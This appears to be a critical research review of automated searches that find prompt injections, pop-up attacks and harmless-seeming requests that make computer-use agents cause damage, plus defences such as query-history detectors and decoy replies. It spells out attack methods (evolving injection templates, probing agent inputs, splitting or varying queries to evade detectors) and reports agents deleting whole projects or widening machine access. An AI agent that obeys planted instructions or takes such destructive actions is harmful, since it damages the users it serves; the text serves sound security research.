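Attacks on the two agents with the most successes also took the most rewrites on average. If low averages were a sign of a dense region, we might expect the quickest searches on the agents where attacks succeeded most often. The pattern would make sense if only the easy cases succeeded on the other four agents and the hard ones reached the cap. This is only suggestive, since there are six agents and we don't know how many searches each count is based on.

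Even a search without feedback could have produced averages nearly this low. Suppose a model writes up to five independent pop-ups for each task, each with the 34% to 55% chance of success that direct generation achieved. Between 87% and 98% of these runs would succeed, and the successful ones would take 1.7 to 2.2 attempts on average. EVA's averages are mostly lower, which could mean that the feedback helped. But the average over successful runs would also fall without feedback if some tasks were much easier than others.

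Success after one rewrite may also reflect the rewriter's ability to make a large, well-chosen change, rather than a high density of successful texts around the seed. In the hidden-string problem, one mutation usually flips about one bit, so reaching the answer in one step means that the search started close to it. A language model can replace a pop-up's title, body and button in a single rewrite, using what the agent has just revealed about why it refused.

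The researchers also present a projection that places similar attack texts near one another. It includes only successful inputs, which would probably cluster in any case because they come from similar seeds, concern the same four websites, and went through a rewriter that pushes text in one of two directions. Failed pop-ups from the same searches might lie in the same cluster.

Some fairly simple experiments could separate these explanations:

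| Experiment | Result that would favour a dense region | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Report every search, including those that reach the cap | Nearly all succeed | Many fail |
| Use a weak rewriter that sees neither the task nor the agent's reasoning | Success stays high | Success falls towards the seeds' rate |
| Reword successful pop-ups at random while keeping their meaning | Most still work | Most stop working |
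| Add failed pop-ups to the projection | Failures lie mostly outside the cluster | Failures and successes mix |

The second experiment is probably the most informative, because it removes the rewriter's skill and knowledge while leaving the agent unchanged. The third would also help show whether the successful attacks come from a region where almost any wording works or are isolated from one another.

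### Evidence from newer agents

The agents in these tests were old or small. One was OpenAI's preview of GPT-4V, released in 2023, and the other five were open models with seven or eight billion parameters. There seems to be no direct replication of EVA on current leading agents, but two later studies bear on its conclusions.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as computer-use agents. Their attack plants a comment in a forum thread that the agent reads, and a language model revises the approach after failures. An attack counted as a success only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out both the harmful action and the user's own task. They allowed up to ten attempts on each of the 50 tasks.

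On tasks it eventually breached, the attack needed an average of 1.2 to 3.2 rollouts for its first success, depending on the agent, which is close to EVA's averages. But it breached only 54% of tasks on Opus 4.6, 28% on Gemini and 24% on Opus 4.8. On Opus 4.8, all ten attempts failed on 38 of the 50 tasks. Including those failures, the search used more than 30 rollouts per breached task. EVA's averages could leave out a similar share of failures.

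Xiong and colleagues also ran ten attempts per task without using feedback from failures. The success rates were 34%, 8% and 10% on the same three agents. The full search scored 14 to 20 percentage points higher, which suggests that feedback helped more than drawing new attacks at random. The researchers have not reported such a comparison for EVA's discovery phase.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested one of EVA's targets, Qwen3-VL-8B, with six fixed pop-ups on copies of ten websites. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went beyond a click to request a file, type into a fake sign-in page or grant a permission. Without any search, the attacks succeeded in 89% of runs when the agent could select elements from a list and 92% when it worked from screenshots alone.

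These high rates may come partly from the design of the test, which would weaken them as evidence that successful pop-ups are common, even for this small model. Each pop-up had only one button, and the page behind it was a static picture, so an agent that ignored the pop-up had little else it could usefully do. In EVA, by contrast, the agent could also close the pop-up.

Zhang and colleagues then evolved pop-ups against several defences and reused them on two newer but still fairly small models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Averaged across defences, the reused attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs. This is reasonable evidence that small agents remain vulnerable to pop-ups, but not of how the larger commercial agents would respond.

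### The alignment paradox

Lu and colleagues also propose an "alignment paradox", in which training an agent to be cooperative and careful makes it more willing to obey a pop-up that looks like a legitimate requirement. The published *EVA* instead calls the problem "a fundamental alignment flaw" in its abstract. The idea is plausible, since a model that has learned to respect warnings may also respect fake ones.

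The experiments don't test it, however, because they never vary alignment on its own. The six agents differ in size, developer, training data and age, and any of these could be the reason one is more vulnerable than another.

The share of successful attacks that worked through trust rises from 20% on Qwen2-VL to 91% on Qwen2.5-VL and 86% on Qwen3-VL. The search makes a pop-up more credible only after the agent dismisses it, and more urgent only after the agent ignores it, so the rise may simply mean that the newer models close pop-ups more often. That would be a sign of caution rather than greater trust, and would not support the paradox. Choosing between credibility and urgency by coin toss would show which appeal works better on each model.

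Greater capability could also explain some of the vulnerability. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) studied dark patterns, which are deceptive designs such as adding premium shipping to an order by default. On 600 generated tasks, these designs steered the four models with the same basic agent set-up in 71% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. Without the deceptive elements, the agents completed almost every task, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

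Cuvin and colleagues report that dark patterns became more effective as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. A more capable model may be better at noticing and following cues on a page, including misleading ones, without being more deferential. But the trend is not uniform. In the main comparison, the dark patterns steered GPT-5 in 71% of attempts and the older GPT-4o in 79%.

An agent may also follow a pop-up because it is stuck. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compares one large Qwen model with and without attacks. It reports that an agent could carry out an injected instruction even on a task it could not have completed without the attack, and suggests that clear instructions offer a "shortcut" to an agent that is struggling to plan. This might matter in EVA too, where one Amazon task asks for the most expensive MacBook Pro in the "Automotive" category.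 Comparing how often attacks succeed on tasks that each agent can and can't complete without a pop-up would test this explanation.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* that stronger safety alignment increasingly mitigates prompt injection. They say this to explain why they studied another kind of attack, so it is weak evidence by itself. Xiong and colleagues' results are consistent with this claim, since the newer Claude model resisted more of their attacks than the older one, but the two models probably differ in more than alignment.

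A proper test of the paradox would compare versions of one base model that have similar ability but different amounts of safety training. Researchers would show every version the same pop-ups, some that appeal to safety and others that are equally relevant but don't. If the paradox holds, safety training should increase obedience to the pop-ups that appeal to safety more than to the others.

### A guard against pop-ups

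Lu and colleagues argue that two common defences would not stop EVA. A perplexity filter flags unnatural text, and these pop-ups read like ordinary notices. Blurring the screenshot can remove fine pixel noise, but it leaves a large window and its message mostly intact.

They propose putting a small multimodal model in front of the agent as a guard. It would look for pop-ups that both convey urgency and block the page, then hide them or pause for a person to check. They suggest this as future work and give no test results.

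In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues further trained an existing guard model on their own attack pages. The original guard barely reduced the success of the fixed attacks. After the extra training, their success fell to zero with both kinds of agent. However, the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so the result doesn't show that the guard would recognise new pop-ups.

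The retrained guard also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot-only agent and 77% with the agent that could read the page's elements. The original guard had flagged about 1% of them. On harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, retraining raised the false alarm rate from zero to between 42% and 46%. EVA's proposed guard would face a similar difficulty, because a genuine notice that a session is about to expire is also urgent and may block the page. If the guard paused for a person each time, the user would have to deal with many of the interruptions the agent was supposed to handle.

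## How does the search work on agents that carry out long tasks?

EVA could score a pop-up from the agent's next click. But many failures of computer-use agents appear only after dozens of actions, so a search for them has to test each candidate with a whole rollout.

Suppose a user asks an agent to gather photos of tulips into one folder. A tester wants to know whether some ordinary wording of this request leads the agent to rename the photos too. In one rollout, the agent takes 30 actions and renames the files at the 22nd. The tester has to wait for this result, which doesn't show which words in the request led to the renaming. The judge has to find the renaming among 29 proper actions and decide whether the user would have minded it. The tester then has to restore the old file names, or the next rollout will start with photos that have already been renamed.

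Restoring the environment can take as long as running the agent. In *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), one successful search for an attack on a web agent took about 15 minutes, including 5 minutes 22 seconds to set up and reset the test websites and 5 minutes 8 seconds for the agent's browsing. Sun and Karafili's searches could use at least 80 queries each. If every query took a rollout and a reset of that length, 80 queries would take 14 hours on one machine.

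A search on agents therefore has to get more out of each test, or avoid tests that are unlikely to succeed.

### Ordinary requests that lead to damage

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, ICML) presents AutoElicit, a system for finding ordinary requests that lead a computer-use agent to do damage. There is no attacker, and the damage comes from how the agent interprets the request.

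In one example, the original task was to publish changes to a coding project, and AutoElicit added a vague request to clean up the workspace first. The agent deleted all the project's files, which had no saved history, and published an empty update. In another, the task was to set up a restricted account, and the agent switched on password login for the whole machine.

Jones and colleagues count a behaviour only if it is unsafe, departs from what the user would have wanted, and follows from a harmless request. It must also be deliberate, so clicking "Delete" when aiming for "Save" doesn't count. They check for intent by reading the agent's written reasoning. One of their agents, OpenAI's Operator, doesn't provide any, so they judge it by its actions and screenshots alone.

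The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work on a virtual Ubuntu machine. One domain, OS, covers tools such as the file manager and terminal, and the other, Multi-Apps, covers work across several programs.

AutoElicit prepares its seeds before the main search. An agent first carries out each original task once to record normal behaviour. A language model then proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and a slightly altered request that makes it more likely, often by leaving out a limit or giving the agent more discretion. Three other models grade each proposal, and AutoElicit keeps those that a majority approve. This produced 361 seeds from 66 tasks and cost $225. The seeds are harmless as written, but they already differ from the original tasks.

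The main search then takes one seed at a time:

1. The agent carries out the request on a fresh virtual machine, in up to 50 steps.
2. A language model summarises each action and its effect, treating the screenshots as better evidence than the agent's own account.
3. Another model reads the summary, scores from 0 to 100 whether the agent did something harmful, and rates the severity. The search normally counts a score above 50 as a success and stops.
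4. After a failure, a model reads the history of earlier attempts, works out why the agent stayed safe, and writes a new request.
5. The three graders check the new request before the agent sees it. If it fails, a model revises it until it passes or reaches a limit. The search then returns to step 1.

Steps 1 to 4 form the outer loop, which runs at most ten times, and step 5 is the inner loop. The graders check whether a real user might make the request, whether it keeps the original goal, and whether it can sensibly be read in a safe way. Without these checks, the search could produce a prompt that causes a deletion by directly requesting one.

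The inner loop also reduces the number of rollouts. In the OS domain, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and GPT-5 rewriting the requests, the average search revised the request 9.3 times in the inner loop but ran the agent only 4.6 times. The rollouts cost $448, or 77% of the total, while checking and revising the wording cost $88.

AutoElicit uses iterative refinement rather than a genetic algorithm. Each search revises a single request, with no population or crossover, but the model that rewrites the request can draw on every earlier attempt.

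### What AutoElicit found

The table shows the results with GPT-5 rewriting the requests:

| Agent | Domain | Seeds counted | Seeds that succeeded | Average rollouts per search | Average cost per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OS | 109 | 72.5% | 4.6 | $4.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-Apps | 194 | 60.8% | 6.2 | $7.61 |
| Operator | OS | 136 | 81.6% | 4.5 | $2.85 |
| Operator | Multi-Apps | 171 | 67.8% | 5.6 | $5.16 |
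| Claude Opus 4.5 | OS | 60 | 85.0% | 5.0 | $15.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-Apps | 60 | 86.7% | 4.2 | $17.70 |

(The paper's text gives the two Opus success rates the other way round, but its results table and severity ratings support this order.)

For Haiku and Operator, the success rates leave out tasks where the original request led to harm in any of five runs. The averages for rollouts and cost cover all the seeds, including those whose searches failed, while EVA's averages leave out failed searches. If every failed search on Opus used all ten rollouts, the successful ones took about 4.1 on average in the OS domain and 3.3 in Multi-Apps. The averages for successful searches would be higher if some failed searches stopped early because the wording could not pass the inner loop.

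On the same 120 seeds, the evaluator recorded some harm from Haiku on 65% of the OS seeds and 80% of the Multi-Apps seeds, compared with 85% and 88% from Opus. These results suggest that the more capable model was no safer on these requests, but each result comes from a single search per seed. The success rates also make Opus look less safe than Haiku, but they are a less fair comparison because the researchers did not remove tasks that already led to harm from the Opus sample.

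Much of the harm was minor. In Haiku's OS results, the evaluator rated 30% of all seeds as leading to minimal or low harm, meaning the behaviour had no real consequences or its effects were easy to reverse. It rated 42% as medium or worse, including 10% as high or critical.

The choice of model for rewriting the requests made little difference. When Haiku, rather than GPT-5, rewrote them, success rates on Haiku fell from 72.5% to 70.6% in the OS domain and from 60.8% to 58.2% in Multi-Apps.

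Jones and colleagues also used a language model to group the successful requests by what they had in common. In one recurring pattern, vague clean-up requests led the agents to delete too much. More generally, the agents did not reliably preserve data or limit the scope of their changes unless the user told them to.

### How many of the successes were real?

Three researchers reviewed 166 rollouts that the evaluator had counted as successes and confirmed 79.5% of them by majority vote. The paper calls this figure a true positive rate, but it is precision, because it doesn't account for harm that the evaluator missed.

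The researchers reviewed 50 rollouts that the evaluator had passed as safe and found one harmful case, in which Haiku had changed an autosave setting for no reason. The evaluator therefore seems to miss little harm, but with a sample of only 50, as many as 10% of the rollouts it passed could plausibly be harmful.

For Haiku alone, reviewers confirmed 76.8% of the successes they checked. Applying this rate to the main results would lower its success rates from 72.5% to about 56% in the OS domain and from 60.8% to about 47% in Multi-Apps. This correction is rough because the reviewers saw only one successful seed per task.

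The correction can be much larger in a particular test. Jones and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 on the 30 OS seeds that had led to the most severe harm on Haiku. When GPT-5 rewrote the requests, the reviewers confirmed 17 of the 28 successes the evaluator counted. On the equivalent Multi-Apps seeds, they confirmed 24 of 27.

Most mistakes concerned judgement rather than facts. More than half of the false successes involved behaviour that at least one reviewer considered harmless or justified, and about a third involved a request that a reviewer found too leading or unrealistic. The reviewers were unanimous on only 70.5% of the rollouts. They could also see the evaluator's explanation, which might have made them more likely to agree with it.

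### Refinement or repetition?

Depending on the setting, 68.8% to 86.2% of AutoElicit's successes needed at least one refinement beyond the seed. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from execution is important, but repeated tries alone could produce a similar figure.

Suppose that rewriting has no effect and every rollout has a 15% chance of causing harm. With a limit of ten rollouts per search, 80% of searches would succeed. Searches would average 5.4 rollouts, counting the failed ones, and 81% of the successes would come after the first rollout. All three numbers are close to AutoElicit's.

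The researchers' repeat tests count against this explanation. They reran 152 successful requests to Haiku, from eight OS tasks, five times each. An automatic judge found harm in 57.6% of these rollouts, far more than the 15% in the example. Even if some seeds were much more effective than others, those seeds would tend to succeed on the first rollout. If rewriting made no difference, at least 58% of successes would have come on the first rollout, but only 14% to 31% did. The gap remains even if about a quarter of the harm found in the repeat tests was a false alarm, so the rewritten requests were probably more effective than the seeds.

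This inference combines results from different sets of tasks. Running each unaltered seed ten times would be a more direct test. Jones and colleagues do report that AutoElicit clearly beat two search methods adapted from earlier work, and that removing the inner loop reduced both the success rate and the quality of the requests.

The check on the original tasks is useful but lenient. A task that leads to harm in 10% of runs would still have a 59% chance of passing five runs without harm. Ten more runs of the same unaltered task would then produce harm at least once 65% of the time.

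The repeat tests also show that a successful request does not reliably reproduce a failure. For 87.5% of the requests, at least one of the five repeats caused harm, while the other 12.5% caused no harm in any repeat. A developer who tries to fix an agent therefore can't tell from one safe rollout whether the fix worked.

### Reusing the requests on other agents

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so it helps if a request found on one agent also works on others. Jones and colleagues tested 117 requests that human reviewers had confirmed, 50 from searches on Haiku and 67 from searches on Opus. They ran each request three times on each of seven other agents, without further rewriting, and counted it as transferring to an agent if at least one of the three runs caused harm.

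By this measure, transfer ranged from 35.0% on EvoCUA-32B to 53.8% on OpenCUA-72B, both open models. The rates were 41.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.7% on Operator. The chance of harm in any one run is probably lower than these rates. A transfer rate of 41.0% could mean harm in as few as 14% of runs, if each successful request worked only once, or as many as 41%, if each worked every time.

Requests found on Opus transferred to every agent more often than those found on Haiku. On Sonnet, for example, the rates were 47.8% and 32.0%. The researchers suggest that a request that misleads a stronger agent is more likely to mislead a weaker one. But the Opus requests came from seeds chosen because they had already led to severe harm on Haiku, so better seeds could also explain the difference. The transfer rates also don't subtract any harm that an agent would have caused on the original tasks.

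### Searching with only success or failure

A failed rollout gives AutoElicit's refinement model a lot of information because the model receives an account of what the agent did. But an attacker who plants instructions in an email may learn only whether the agent eventually followed them. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a search designed for this case.

AgentVigil evolves prompt injections, so it assumes an attacker. Each candidate is a reusable template with blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. The initial population comes from published research, online examples and handwritten ideas. A small language model then edits the templates in the same five ways as GPTFUZZER. One of these is crossover, which makes AgentVigil a true evolutionary search.

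Like GPTFUZZER, AgentVigil tests each template on many cases, here combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The score is

*F* = *s*/*n* + *C* × *b*/*n*

where *n* is the number of combinations tested, *s* is the number of successes, *b* is the number of successes on combinations that no earlier template had beaten, and *C* is a constant. Suppose that *C* is 1 and each template faces 20 combinations. A template with seven successes, none of them new, scores 0.35. One with six successes, two of them new, scores 0.40 and ranks higher. This rewards templates that open up new cases.

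The search chooses which template to edit next using a close variant of the standard formula that Yu and colleagues tried, which favours templates that have scored well or that it has rarely visited. Each new template also counts as a visit to all its ancestors, so the search gradually moves away from families it has already explored. Wang and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search, but it compares all the templates at once instead of working down the family tree as GPTFUZZER does.

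Wang and colleagues limited the search to ten iterations, but each iteration could require many rollouts. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools such as email and calendars, each iteration produced three new templates. Each template was tested on a random quarter of the user tasks and attacker goals. The 30 templates needed roughly 270 to 1,070 rollouts, depending on how the researchers combined the two samples. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for web agents, each iteration produced ten templates. Testing all 100 on all 99 search tasks would have taken 9,900 rollouts.

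The starting collection accounts for much of the success:

| Benchmark and model | Benchmark's handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's starting templates | After ten iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, the better starting templates added 25 percentage points and the search added eight. The 70% figure for VWA-adv comes from the paper's text, but its results table gives 60% for the five best templates. With the lower figure, the search added only six points. In the results for these five templates, a task counts as a success if any one of them works, so each task gets five chances.

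Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the design on AgentDojo. When they started the search from the benchmark's handwritten attacks instead, progress stopped after about four iterations. When they replaced the scoring and selection rules with random selection, progress was much slower. They replaced both rules at once, so the test doesn't show whether the reward for new cases helps by itself.

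The evolved templates worked on new tasks but less consistently on new models. On unseen AgentDojo tasks, they succeeded on 65% with o3-mini, the model used in the search. The rate was 19% with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, below the handwritten attacks' 25% and 8%. On VWA-adv, templates evolved against GPT-4o did better than handwritten ones on Gemini 2.0 Flash (67% compared with 50%) but worse on Claude (42% compared with 51%). The search had probably adapted the templates to the model it tested them on. All of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

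### Following the agent's path

MUZZLE also searches for prompt injections, but it uses far more information about each rollout. The attacker runs their own copy of the agent and reads the traffic between the agent and its language model, which goes beyond black-box access. Once the search has found an attack, the attacker needs only an ordinary user account to plant it.

The search begins by running the user's task with no attack and recording what the agent looks at. A language model then uses this record to rank the places where an outsider could leave text that the agent will read, such as a reply to a forum post. The agent also carries out the attacker's goal as a separate task to establish which steps the goal requires.

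MUZZLE then reduces the number of full rollouts. It puts a placeholder in the chosen spot and reruns the agent to record the exact input in which the placeholder first appears. An adapted version of PAIR writes and revises texts to replace the placeholder, and MUZZLE sends each resulting input to the agent's language model as a single query. If the model's next step departs from the user's task, the text is promising enough for a full rollout.

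After the full rollout, a judge labels the attempt a success if the agent completed the attacker's goal, a partial success if it adopted the goal but didn't finish, and a failure if it ignored the goal. Where possible, a program also checks the result directly, for instance by confirming that a deleted page is gone. The search writes a new text if the agent saw the last one and ignored it, or tries the next place on its list if the text was cut off or never appeared. Like AutoElicit, MUZZLE refines its attempts one after another and doesn't use crossover.

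Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on copies of four web applications, including a code-hosting site, a forum and a marketplace. In the main experiment, they ran it five times on each of 11 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using an agent called BrowserUse with GPT-4o. Adding up their results gives the following cumulative curve for the 55 runs:

| Rounds of refinement | Agent adopted the attacker's goal | Agent completed the attacker's goal |
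|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (73%) | 9 (16%) |
| 1 | 43 (78%) | 14 (25%) |
| 2 | 43 (78%) | 16 (29%) |
| 3 | 43 (78%) | 17 (31%) |
| 4 | 43 (78%) | 17 (31%) |
| 5 | 43 (78%) | 18 (33%) |

Refinement doubled the number of completed attacks but hardly changed how often the agent adopted the goal. Getting the agent to adopt a harmful goal was therefore easier than getting it to complete a long sequence of harmful steps. In all five attempts to make an agent on the marketplace delete a table from a separate database, the agent adopted the goal in the first rollout, but no attack fully succeeded until the second round of refinement. Some of the later successes could be due to repetition, since the researchers do not report rerunning the first text the same number of times. Many runs ended before the fifth round because the search had used up the places on its list.

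The agent's design affected whether it returned to the user's task after an attack began. GPT-4o often did. On the forum, it began pursuing the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs and completed it in seven. GPT-4.1 began pursuing the goal in ten runs and completed it in all ten. On the code-hosting site, BrowserUse completed three of the 11 attacks it began, compared with seven of nine for Agent-E, which uses one model to plan and another to operate the browser. Agent-E's planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the browser model has switched tasks. A judge that recorded only success or failure would have missed the attacks that agents began but didn't complete.

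Syros and colleagues report that MUZZLE discovered 44 distinct attacks. That count equals the number of completed attacks in 100 runs across all the models and agents, so it includes repeated successes at the same goal.

The researchers also compared MUZZLE with WASP, an earlier benchmark that uses fixed templates, on goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. Over ten runs on each of three applications, MUZZLE's texts succeeded 86.7% of the time and WASP's 20%. Because of how the goals were chosen, the 86.7% measures how reliably MUZZLE's attacks worked when repeated. The 33% in the main experiment is a better guide to how often a new search will succeed.

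## Why is searching against a live target costly and slow to adapt?

MUZZLE ran its own copy of the agent on copies of websites, so it could reset everything and try again. This is offline search, in which an attacker looks for a working input on a copy or a substitute and uses it on the real system later. In online search, the attacker sends every candidate to the system under attack. The results apply to the right target, but the attacker pays for each test, and the operator can slow, mislead or block the search.

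### What a search costs

For an agent, the number of rollouts in a search is

candidates per round × rounds × repeats of each candidate

The total cost is the number of rollouts times the cost of each one, which includes running the agent, judging the result and resetting the environment. Suppose each rollout takes 4 minutes and costs $0.40. The table compares a population search with a single lineage that stops after five rounds.

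| | Population search | Single lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 20 | 1 |
| Rounds | 30 | 5 |
| Repeats of each candidate | 3 | 3 |
| Rollouts | 1,800 | 15 |
| Cost | $720 | $6 |
| Time, one rollout after another | 120 hours | 1 hour |
| Time, with every test in a round at once | 2 hours | 20 minutes |

For the price of the population search, one could run 120 of the short searches. If each short search had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 120 would succeed 91% of the time, so the population search would have to succeed more often than that to justify its price. But short searches on the same target aren't really independent, and on a hard target all 120 may fail for the same reason.

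Repeats account for much of the cost, but with only three per candidate, some weak candidates will still score well by chance. Ten repeats per candidate would make the scores more reliable but raise the cost to $2,400.

A cheaper plan is to test every candidate once and give only the best five their two extra tests. Each round then takes 30 rollouts instead of 60, which halves the cost to $360. But a candidate that works half the time will fail its only test half the time, and the search may discard it.

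Real prices can be much higher than $0.40. In the AutoElicit experiments, a search on Claude Opus 4.5 cost two to four times as much as one on Haiku. Jones and colleagues also ran fewer seeds on Opus. Dividing the cost of an Opus search in the OS domain by its average number of rollouts gives about $3.10 per rollout, including rewriting and judging. At that price, the population search would cost about $5,600.

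Running tests in parallel saves hours but no money. Each round has to wait for the previous round's results, so the population search takes at least two hours even with unlimited machines. On a live service, 60 simultaneous sessions with similar wording would probably attract more attention than one.

### Obstacles on a live system

Rate limits and account bans mostly affect long searches. If a service allowed 100 rollouts a day, the population search would take 18 days, while the short search would fit into one day. If each rollout had a 1% chance of getting the account closed, the short search would finish on its first account 86% of the time, while the population search would lose 18 accounts on average.

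An attacker also sees less than EVA and MUZZLE did, and may learn only whether the agent followed the planted text. If it didn't, the attacker can't tell whether the agent ignored the text, distrusted it or never loaded that part of the page, and each case calls for a different change.

The search is larger because the attacker doesn't know the user's task. An agent that reads a planted comment may be comparing prices, returning shoes or looking up opening hours, so the text has to work in many situations. Testing each candidate on five tasks instead of one would raise the population search to 9,000 rollouts and its cost to $3,600.

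If the attacker has no copy of the agent and relies on real visits, the search can take months. One round of the population search needs 60 visits. If ten agents a day read the page, a round takes six days and the whole search takes 180 days.

In that time, the site may change its layout, or the developer may update the model. A search that keeps its best candidates would then be comparing scores from the old system with scores from the new one. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that suffixes made with Greedy Coordinate Gradient worked less often on OpenAI's models than earlier papers had found, and that none of 50 worked on GPT-4. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime, but they did not test this.

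### Detecting runs of similar queries

An evolutionary search sends many slightly different versions of the same input, which few ordinary users do. An operator can therefore look for this pattern even if no single query seems suspicious. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first such defence they knew of, for image classifiers, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a history of each user's queries. A small neural network turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in the user's history and calculates their average distance from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account and the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the defence by the number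 of detections per successful attack, which is roughly the number of accounts an attacker would need.

Two standard attacks on CIFAR-10 images always succeeded in the end, but one set off 288 detections in about 14,700 queries and the other set off 6,377 in about 325,000. Both rates work out to one detection for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything, so it was catching these attacks almost as soon as it could.

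Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to evade their own detector. The most successful attack worked on 76% of pictures and still caused 97 detections per success. They estimated that an attacker would have to spend about $1,500 on queries per picture to avoid every detection, at Google's image classification prices at the time. Without the defence, the same attack would have cost about $20. Storing the last 10,000 queries would cost the operator less than a tenth of a cent per user each month.

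Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the pictures in the training set if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. They acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. Real customers also send runs of similar pictures for good reasons, such as several photographs of the same product, and a random stream of training pictures contains few such runs.

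The detector misses attacks prepared offline on another model. To stop these attacks, Chen and colleagues combined it with a classifier trained on adversarial pictures. In one test, the attacks' success rate fell from 59% to 16%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

*Blacklight* (2020) also points out that Chen and colleagues tested their detector only on small pictures, and that it clears its history after each detection, so it flags only a small share of an attack's queries. This helps a persistent attacker with many accounts. *Blacklight* instead compares short codes computed from each picture. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), other researchers have since defeated detectors based on similarity, including *Blacklight*. The 2026 paper proposes a second check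 for patterns over time in the classifier's answers.

### From pictures to prompts

The idea is harder to apply to language models because many searches against them are short. A detector that needs 50 similar queries would miss a search that ends after 20. Requiring fewer queries would catch short searches sooner, but in the image experiments, comparing fewer neighbours meant using a stricter similarity threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%. A stricter threshold makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by varying the queries.

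Ordinary use of language models also produces runs of similar queries. A student may reword the same question several times, and a company may send thousands of messages a day from one template. Agents are a particular problem because each step of a rollout typically resends much of the earlier conversation, so thirty consecutive queries may be nearly identical even when nobody is attacking the model.

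*TwinGate* (2026), a defence for language models, also relies on a history of queries. It is designed to stop attackers who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments and send them anonymously. For example, someone who wants a planting calendar from the garden-shop chatbot might ask separately about frost dates, soil temperature and how long bulbs keep. Because the operator can't tell which queries come from the same person, *TwinGate* compares each query with all users' past queries. It also has to let through the many harmless queries that happen to share a purpose.

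Detecting the fragments is a different problem from detecting an evolutionary search, because the fragments differ in wording but serve one goal, while a search sends many versions of the same request. A shared history could help with both, since it would still connect an attacker's queries after they change accounts. But it would store everyone's queries together, and an operator would have to weigh the privacy risk.

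### Giving the search false successes

An operator can also let the search continue but corrupt its feedback. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents ProAct, a system that answers suspected attacks with harmless decoys. The attacker's judge scores a decoy as a success, so the search stops with nothing useful.

In the tulip example, the chatbot might reply, "Certainly! Here is the full planting calendar in code", followed by meaningless symbols. Some chatbots produce this kind of empty compliance by accident, whereas ProAct produces it on purpose. If *J* is the attacker's judge and *G* is a perfect judge, each giving 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, the system tries to maximise

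*J*(reply) × (1 − *G*(reply))

This equals 1 only when the attacker's judge sees a success and there isn't one.

In ProAct, one language model checks whether the target has refused a request. If it has, a second model writes a decoy from a short summary of the topic, without seeing the request. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like a real harmful answer and, if it doesn't, explains why so that the second model can improve it. The defence therefore runs its own small search, using its judge as a substitute for the attacker's.

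Zhao and colleagues tested four automated attacks on six models. These are the success rates for two of the models on 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark:

| Attack | GPT-4.1 mini | With ProAct | GPT-5 mini | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 4% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 6% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| DAGR | 86% | 31% | 32% | 3% |
| X-Teaming | 77% | 13% | 54% | 29% |

TAP is the method from *Tree of Attacks*, DAGR is a newer method that also works on single prompts, and X-Teaming plans whole conversations. Across all attacks and four sets of requests, the average reduction in success rate ranged from 11 percentage points on GPT-5 mini to 61 on a small Qwen model. The decoys worked less well in some cases, such as on Llama 3 8B, where X-Teaming's success rate on one set of requests fell only from 95% to 74%.

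Sample size also seems to affect the measured success rate. On 100 requests from the AIR-Bench benchmark, ProAct cut X-Teaming's success rate against an open OpenAI model from 89% to 11%. On the full set of 3,817 requests, the rate with ProAct was 30%. Zhao and colleagues correctly say that their conclusions hold on the larger set, but the success rate with ProAct was nearly three times as high there.

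It is also unclear how they decided which attacks had succeeded. They say they used the attack programs' own reports, but a program that mistakes a decoy for a success would report it as one. They must have excluded decoys somehow, and the results depend on how well they did it.

The defence's main weakness is that it relies on the attacker stopping at the first apparent success. A person who read the decoy would find nothing useful in it and could restart the search. A stronger automatic judge may not detect the decoys. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how fully a reply complied, GPT-4.1 mini gave the decoys an average of 4.8 and GPT-5 gave them 4.5. Zhao and colleagues did not test attackers who know that the target uses decoys.

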